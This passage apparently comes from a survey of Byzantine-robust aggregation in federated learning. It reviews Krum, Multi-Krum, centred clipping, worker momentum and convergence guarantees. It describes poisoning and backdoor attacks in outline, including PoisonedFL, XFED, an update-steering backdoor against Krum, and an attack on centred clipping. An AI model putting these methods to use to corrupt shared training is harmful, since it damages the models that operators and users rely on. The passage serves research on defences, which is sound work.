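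At these shares, no attack, including new ones the researchers designed for the purpose, lowered accuracy under a robust rule by more than about one percentage point on any of three datasets. They tested Multi-Krum, trimmed mean and norm bounding, in which the server shrinks any update longer than a set length and then averages. Norm bounding takes about as little computation as plain averaging, while Multi-Krum has to compare every pair of updates. Even with 1% of the clients malicious, accuracy mostly fell by less than one point. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious, accuracy did not fall under Multi-Krum or trimmed mean, and it fell by less than five points under norm bounding.

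Sampling explains much of this. If the server picks 50 clients per round and 0.01% are malicious, an attacker takes part in about one round in 200.

Shejwalkar and colleagues go further and claim that plain averaging is also highly robust in practice. This claim is much less convincing. They score each run by the best accuracy the model reached in any round, yet they also write that averaging learns nothing more once the server picks a single model-poisoning client. A good score may therefore reflect the model before the server first picked an attacker. To keep that accuracy, the operator would have to notice the damage and go back to an earlier copy. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. When 0.01% of clients carry out model poisoning on FEMNIST, the introduction gives a loss of ten points and the results section gives about two.

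The study is a good answer to the earlier attacks for Multi-Krum in a large network of phones, but not for Krum or Bulyan. The researchers left those two out of the attack tests, partly because both lose accuracy even when nobody attacks. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 clients whose data differed, plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2%, Bulyan 81.1% and Krum 46.9%.

The answer also depends on attackers being rare, and the study assumes that the provider can keep out fake accounts. For federations of up to a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, it dismisses model poisoning as impractical and tests only data poisoning, which had no effect. Model poisoning may be impractical against banks, but one compromised member of a ten-hospital group would be 10% of the clients. The study also leaves out backdoors, which can work without lowering general accuracy.

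### Attacks since 2024

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) describe an attack called PoisonedFL in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2025. The attack uses fake clients. They argue that an attacker can simulate phones on a laptop instead of breaking into real ones. The attack uses only the successive models that the server sends out, and requires no knowledge of the aggregation rule or of any honest update.

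PoisonedFL avoids a weakness of earlier attacks, which choose a new harmful direction in each round, so their effects partly cancel out. In a test on MNIST with trimmed mean, the attack by Fang and colleagues reversed more than 40% of its directions from one round to the next during roughly the last 1,500 rounds, and the model recovered. PoisonedFL picks one random direction at the start and keeps pushing the model that way, with less force when the model stops moving in that direction. There is a proof that a consistent push of this kind can defeat any aggregation rule that keeps no memory of past rounds.

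Xie, Fang and Gong tested PoisonedFL with 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, with a tenth of them taking part in each round. The attack raised the error rate by 16 to 91 percentage points across five datasets and nine aggregation methods, including Multi-Krum. In 29 of the 45 combinations, the model did about as badly as random guessing, or worse. They also tried to detect clients whose updates always push in the same direction, but an attacker who reversed a few random coordinates in each round evaded detection with little loss of effect.

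PoisonedFL mostly did less damage in the experiments in *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026), where it lowered Multi-Krum's accuracy by less than seven points in seven of eight settings. Some of these runs lasted only about 250 rounds, compared with roughly 2,500 in the MNIST test above. This could explain the difference, because the attack relies on damage adding up over time.

XFED, published in April 2026, removes the need for malicious clients to coordinate. Each infected device shifts its own honest update backwards, using the global model's movement in past rounds to judge how far it can go. The same malware gives all the devices the same goal, but they exchange no messages that a firewall could catch. With 20% of the clients malicious, Multi-Krum lost between 10 and 22 points under the stronger version of XFED, and plain averaging lost between 25 and 81.

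FLTrust, in which the server compares updates with one it computes from its own small trusted dataset, was the most effective defence. It lost less than nine points to the same version of the attack. Mouri and colleagues recommend it where such data exist, and otherwise Multi-Krum, provided that fewer than 20% of the clients are malicious. But FLTrust is sensitive to the choice of trusted data. On a dataset of shopping records, its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% as the trusted sample became more skewed.

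They also reject the view that plain averaging is enough in practice. But they tested malicious shares only between 1% and 30%, far above the 0.01% to 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical. The underlying disagreement is over how many devices an attacker can infect, which neither study measured.

*Bypassing Krum* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, August 2026) describes a backdoor attack that exploits Krum's selection step. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the server uses Krum or Multi-Krum but can't see the honest updates. The attacker trains several clean models on its own data to estimate where the honest updates will lie, then steers its backdoored update towards the densest part of that region, where Krum is most likely to choose it.

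Under Krum, the new attack's backdoor worked on every image with the trigger, and accuracy on ordinary images was 91.8%. A crude backdoor that just enlarged the malicious update worked on 7.9% of images with the trigger. Against Multi-Krum, the new attack worked on 99.7%, but an older method that limits the size and direction of the update worked on 99.5%, so the new attack is mainly an improvement against plain Krum.

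The attacker needs data similar to the honest clients' data. The model was small, with about 270,000 parameters. Subramanian and colleagues placed three malicious clients among the ten in every round of the attack, the most that Krum tolerates. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider one malicious client in 10,000 realistic for this kind of attack.

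## Worker momentum and later guarantees

Krum's proof requires the noise in the honest gradients to be small compared with the true gradient, and the 2019 attacks succeed when it is not. The lab's 2020 paper *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* reports that in 394 of 400 training runs under attack, this condition did not hold at any step. The variance-norm ratio was often 10 to 100 times too high, although some of these runs might have passed a test based on the smaller factor proved in 2023. In a 2022 doctoral thesis at the lab, *Practical Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Rouault wrote that flaws in the rules' construction or in an assumption they share had made them "very vulnerable to attacks in practice".

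### Momentum at the workers

Larger batches would lower the ratio, but every worker would have to compute more. The lab's remedy, worker momentum, adds almost no computation. Each worker multiplies the vector it sent last time by a decay factor such as 0.9, adds its new gradient, and sends the result.

Momentum is a standard technique, and the server can also apply it, after aggregation. Whether the workers or the server apply it makes no difference if the server averages, because the average of the workers' sums equals the sum of the averages, but it does matter with a nonlinear rule such as the median. Suppose three workers send 0, 1 and 5 in one round and 5, 0 and 1 in the next, and ignore the decay. The median is 1 both times, so a server that adds up the medians gets 2. If the workers add up their own values first, they send 5, 1 and 6, and the median is 5.

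Where momentum is applied matters for security because it changes which vectors Krum compares. If the server applies it, Krum chooses among the noisy gradients of a single round, and momentum carries any forged vector it picks into later rounds. Much of the noise in the honest vectors cancels before Krum compares them if the workers apply momentum instead.

In the ideal case, the true gradient stays the same from round to round. With a decay of 0.9, the momentum sum approaches 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times the true gradient, so its squared length is 100 times as large. The noise is independent between rounds, so the variances add up to 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … ≈ 5.3 times the original. Worker momentum therefore increases the variance, but the variance-norm ratio falls by a factor of 100/5.3 ≈ 19. Without momentum, each worker would need batches 19 times as large to reduce the ratio as much.

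A curving path can undo this gain. The squared length of the summed gradients consists of their squared lengths plus the inner products between gradients of different rounds. If those inner products cancel out, the squared length grows by the same factor of 5.3 as the variance, and momentum doesn't improve the ratio. If they are negative overall, momentum makes the ratio worse. In a narrow valley of the error surface, for example, training can bounce between the walls, so that the gradient reverses in every round. The sum then shrinks to about 0.53 times a single gradient, and the ratio is 19 times worse than without momentum. If the gradient keeps its length and turns steadily in one plane, momentum helps only when the turn is less than about 26 degrees per round. A smaller learning rate helps, because the gradient changes less over a shorter step.

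### What the experiments found

In *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault tested worker momentum in 736 configurations, with the two attacks of 2019 and six defences. They ran each configuration five times, for 3,680 runs in all. Where an attack had cut the best accuracy by at least 20%, worker momentum always raised it, and in more than 60% of those cases it recovered at least 20%.

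That is a good result for a change that adds so little work. But the score is the highest accuracy a model reached during the run, so a model that learned well and then collapsed would still score well.

The 2020 preprint, which covered 440 runs and three defences, notes an exception for Krum under the reversed-direction attack by Xie and colleagues when nearly half of the workers are Byzantine. The earlier estimate for that attack suggests why. At ε = 0.1, 11 Byzantine workers among 25 succeed when the true gradient is shorter than about 3 standard deviations. Ideal momentum lowers this limit by a factor of √19, to about 0.7. With 5 Byzantine workers, the limit falls from 1.1 to about 0.25, so the attack succeeds only when the gradient is much shorter.

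Worker momentum improved accuracy but did not restore Krum's guarantee. The 2017 proof depends on a variance condition that almost never held in the 400 attacked runs, which include those with worker momentum.

Another weakness of the preprint is that its attacks did not adapt. The small-shift attack always used z = 1.5, and the reversed-direction attack always had a strength of 1.1, which gives a forged vector of −0.1 times the honest mean. An attacker who knows about the momentum could search for a more damaging attack. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), a study of a newer training method, compares the reversed-direction attack with an adaptive one on ordinary gradient descent. Across four momentum settings, the reversed-direction attack lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 8.1 percentage points. The adaptive attack lowered it by 2.7 to 16.7 points, about twice as much at every setting. The best setting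 under the adaptive attack gave 40.9% accuracy, compared with 47.1% with no attack.

### Why a rule needs memory

A different EPFL laboratory independently arrived at worker momentum and supplied the convergence proof that the 2021 paper lacked. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) first show that Krum and the median can fail without an attacker. If an odd number of workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability, the true gradient is 0, but both rules output +1 or −1, however many workers there are.

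Karimireddy and colleagues found a similar effect on MNIST when they made each digit half as common as the one before. With 16 honest workers, each using one image per round, Krum and the median learned only the two most common digits, which made up 75% of the data. The gradient from a rare digit looks like an outlier, so these rules discard it. The trimmed mean was not limited in this way. One image per round is an extreme setting, and Karimireddy and colleagues accept that these rules may be good enough for standard image tasks with large batches.

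Karimireddy and colleagues prove a limit on every rule that uses only the current round's vectors, including Krum and Bulyan. When some workers are Byzantine, each such rule has a simple bowl-shaped problem on which the error stays above a level proportional to f/n times the variance, however long training lasts. The reason is that a rule without memory can't always tell noise from an attack. If a tenth of the vectors lean the same way in every round, each honest worker's noise may lean that way one time in ten, in which case the server should count those vectors. Or the same few Byzantine workers may be sending them every time, in which case the server should ignore them. A single round looks the same in both cases, so the rule must treat them alike and will get one of them wrong.

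Momentum avoids this because averaging over many rounds cancels honest workers' errors but not an attacker's consistent bias. This works only if the Byzantine workers stay the same. If an attacker can take over different workers in each round, the impossibility result applies to every algorithm, even those with memory. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) gives an example with three workers that use momentum. When the identity of the Byzantine worker changed during training, the error levelled off above the optimum at every momentum setting. Worker momentum is also a poor fit for large networks of phones, since a phone that takes part in one round in a thousand has no recent gradients to add up.

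### Centred clipping, and an attack on it

Karimireddy and colleagues combine worker momentum with a new aggregation rule called centred clipping. The server starts from its own output in the previous round, v, and limits how far any worker can pull it away:

output = v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

Here xᵢ is the vector from worker i, and τ is the clipping radius. The five values in the first example were 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and −19.3. With v = 1.0 and τ = 0.5, the forged value lies 20.3 below v, but the server counts it as only 0.5 below. The five differences are −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.4 and −0.5, their average is −0.04, and the output is 0.96. The rule computes one distance per worker, whereas Krum and Bulyan compute one for every pair of workers.

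The proof does not require the noise to be small relative to the true gradient. It shows that the average squared gradient falls towards zero as the number of rounds grows, if the server matches the decay to the learning rate. But it covers centred clipping only up to about 10% Byzantine workers, or two in 25, and one of its constants is 4,000. The experiments used 5 or 11 Byzantine workers among 25, well above this limit. On CIFAR-10, centred clipping with momentum did best in almost every test and came close to the accuracy of training without an attack.

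The attacks in those tests had not been designed for centred clipping. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, pointed out that attackers can work out v, the server's last output. The server sends every worker the new model, so anyone who knows the learning rate can compute v from the change in the model. Earlier attacks placed their forged vectors near the current honest average, which may be far from v, and clipping weakened them. The new attack starts from v and adds a perturbation at right angles to it, short enough to avoid clipping.

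Momentum even helps this attack. Because v changes slowly, perturbations at right angles to it point in similar directions from round to round, and the damage accumulates. When Özfatura and colleagues reversed the sign of the small-shift attack every other round to stop the damage from accumulating, training under the trimmed mean converged normally. In their experiments, the new attack lowered accuracy by up to 33% under centred clipping and other robust rules.

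The proposed fix divides the workers into groups and clips one group after another, moving the reference point each time so that attackers cannot predict it. The attackers in this study were omniscient, so the demonstration is less worrying for systems where workers can't see one another's data. But any worker who knows the learning rate can see the reference point.

### A guarantee without the variance condition

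The Distributed Computing Laboratory produced its own proof the following year. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) presents a framework called RESAM, which replaces the variance condition with two assumptions that are common even in work without attackers. The variance of an honest gradient must stay below a fixed number σ², which can be large, and the true gradient must not change abruptly as the parameters move.

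The aggregation rule must also produce an output whose distance from the average of the honest vectors is at most λ times the largest distance between any two of them. The median, the trimmed mean and a variant of Krum all satisfy this condition for any f below n/2, each with its own λ. When the honest vectors are close together, an attacker can therefore move the output only a short distance from their average.

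With momentum, each worker averages its gradients over several rounds, so the honest vectors differ less from one another. A decay factor closer to 1 reduces these differences further by averaging over more rounds, but the vectors then contain older gradients and lag further behind the true one. RESAM balances these two errors by tying the decay factor to the learning rate. In a longer run, the learning rate is smaller and the model moves less per round, so workers can average over more rounds without their vectors falling far behind. Both errors shrink, and the expected squared gradient can get as close to zero as the operator likes.

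So the noise no longer has to be small compared with the gradient, but the operator pays in training time. Leaving out constants, the bound on the expected squared gradient is

√( (σ²/T) · (1/(n − f) + λ²(n − f)) )

where T is the number of rounds. For the Krum variant with n = 25 and f = 5, λ is about 2.2 and the second bracket is about 93. The corresponding figure for plain averaging over 25 honest workers is 1/25, or 0.04. Taken literally, the bound calls for more than 2,000 times as many rounds.

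Results in practice were much better than that. With 5 Byzantine workers among 25, training on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 rounds with a momentum decay of 0.99 reached about the same accuracy as training without an attack. This held against four attacks for all the tested rules that meet the condition. Without momentum, some of these attacks did serious damage. Farhadkhani and colleagues also found that centred clipping performed inconsistently. A decay of 0.99 protected it from the small-shift attack but made it much worse against workers that trained on wrong labels. It did better at 0.9.

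Like Krum's original proof, the theorem does not guarantee a good model, because a point with zero gradient can still be a poor one. It also assumes that all honest workers draw from the same data.

### How far can Krum and Multi-Krum be from the honest average?

For workers with different data, *Fixing by Mixing* introduced a finer measure called (f, κ)-robustness. RESAM's λ refers to the two honest vectors that are furthest apart, so one odd worker can make the bound very loose. The newer definition uses the average spread instead. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for every set S of n − f received vectors,

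‖F − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over S)

where x̄ is the average of S. The inequality has to hold for every such set because the server doesn't know which workers are honest. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f).

Because Krum outputs a single worker's vector, its κ stays at about 1 or more even when f is small. The "mixing" in the title refers to the fix, in which the server replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, counting the vector itself, before applying Krum or another rule. This reduces κ to the order of f/n, the best possible.

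Bareilles and colleagues ask for the smallest κ that works for a given rule, and prove upper and lower limits on it for Krum and Multi-Krum. With 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, their formulas come to:

| Rule | Smallest valid κ is at least | and at most |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.5 | 7.8 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging 20 vectors | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Any rule | 0.33 | – |

The 1.5 for Krum comes from a case in which twelve honest workers send 1, while the other eight honest workers and the five Byzantine workers send 0. The honest average is 0.6 and the honest variance is 0.24. Krum outputs 0, since thirteen of the 25 values are 0, and the squared error is 0.36, or 1.5 times the variance. Multi-Krum would average thirteen zeros and seven ones to get 0.35, which is much closer to 0.6. Multi-Krum does worse in other cases, such as when five honest workers send −1, fifteen send 0, and the Byzantine workers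 send values just below 1.

The two ranges overlap, so they don't prove that Multi-Krum is the more robust rule at this size. But Multi-Krum's upper limit falls as it averages more vectors, which fits practitioners' preference for it. The lab's older resilience proof has the same constant for Krum and Multi-Krum, so it could not explain that preference. That proof also appears in *Supplementary proofs*, the appendix to the lab's 2019 training system AggregaThor.

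If the variance-norm ratio is below 1/κ, the expected output cannot point against the true gradient. With κ = 4.4, this requires the true gradient to be at least 2.1 times as long as the standard deviation of an honest gradient, whereas the 2017 proof for Krum required 11.3 times. Ideal momentum with a decay of 0.9 would reduce the 2.1 to about 0.5. Gradients in real training are often shorter than this, and then the limit on distance again allows a reversed update.

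Momentum does not reduce the variation among honest gradients that comes from differences in the workers' data, because those differences recur in every round. *Fixing by Mixing* proves that training with full gradients, which have no sampling noise, reaches a squared gradient norm of at most 4κG², plus a term that vanishes over time. Here G² is an upper bound on the average squared distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest average. For Multi-Krum with κ = 4.4, the final gradient could have a norm of up to about 4.2G. If the workers' data differ enough, an untrained model already satisfies that bound.
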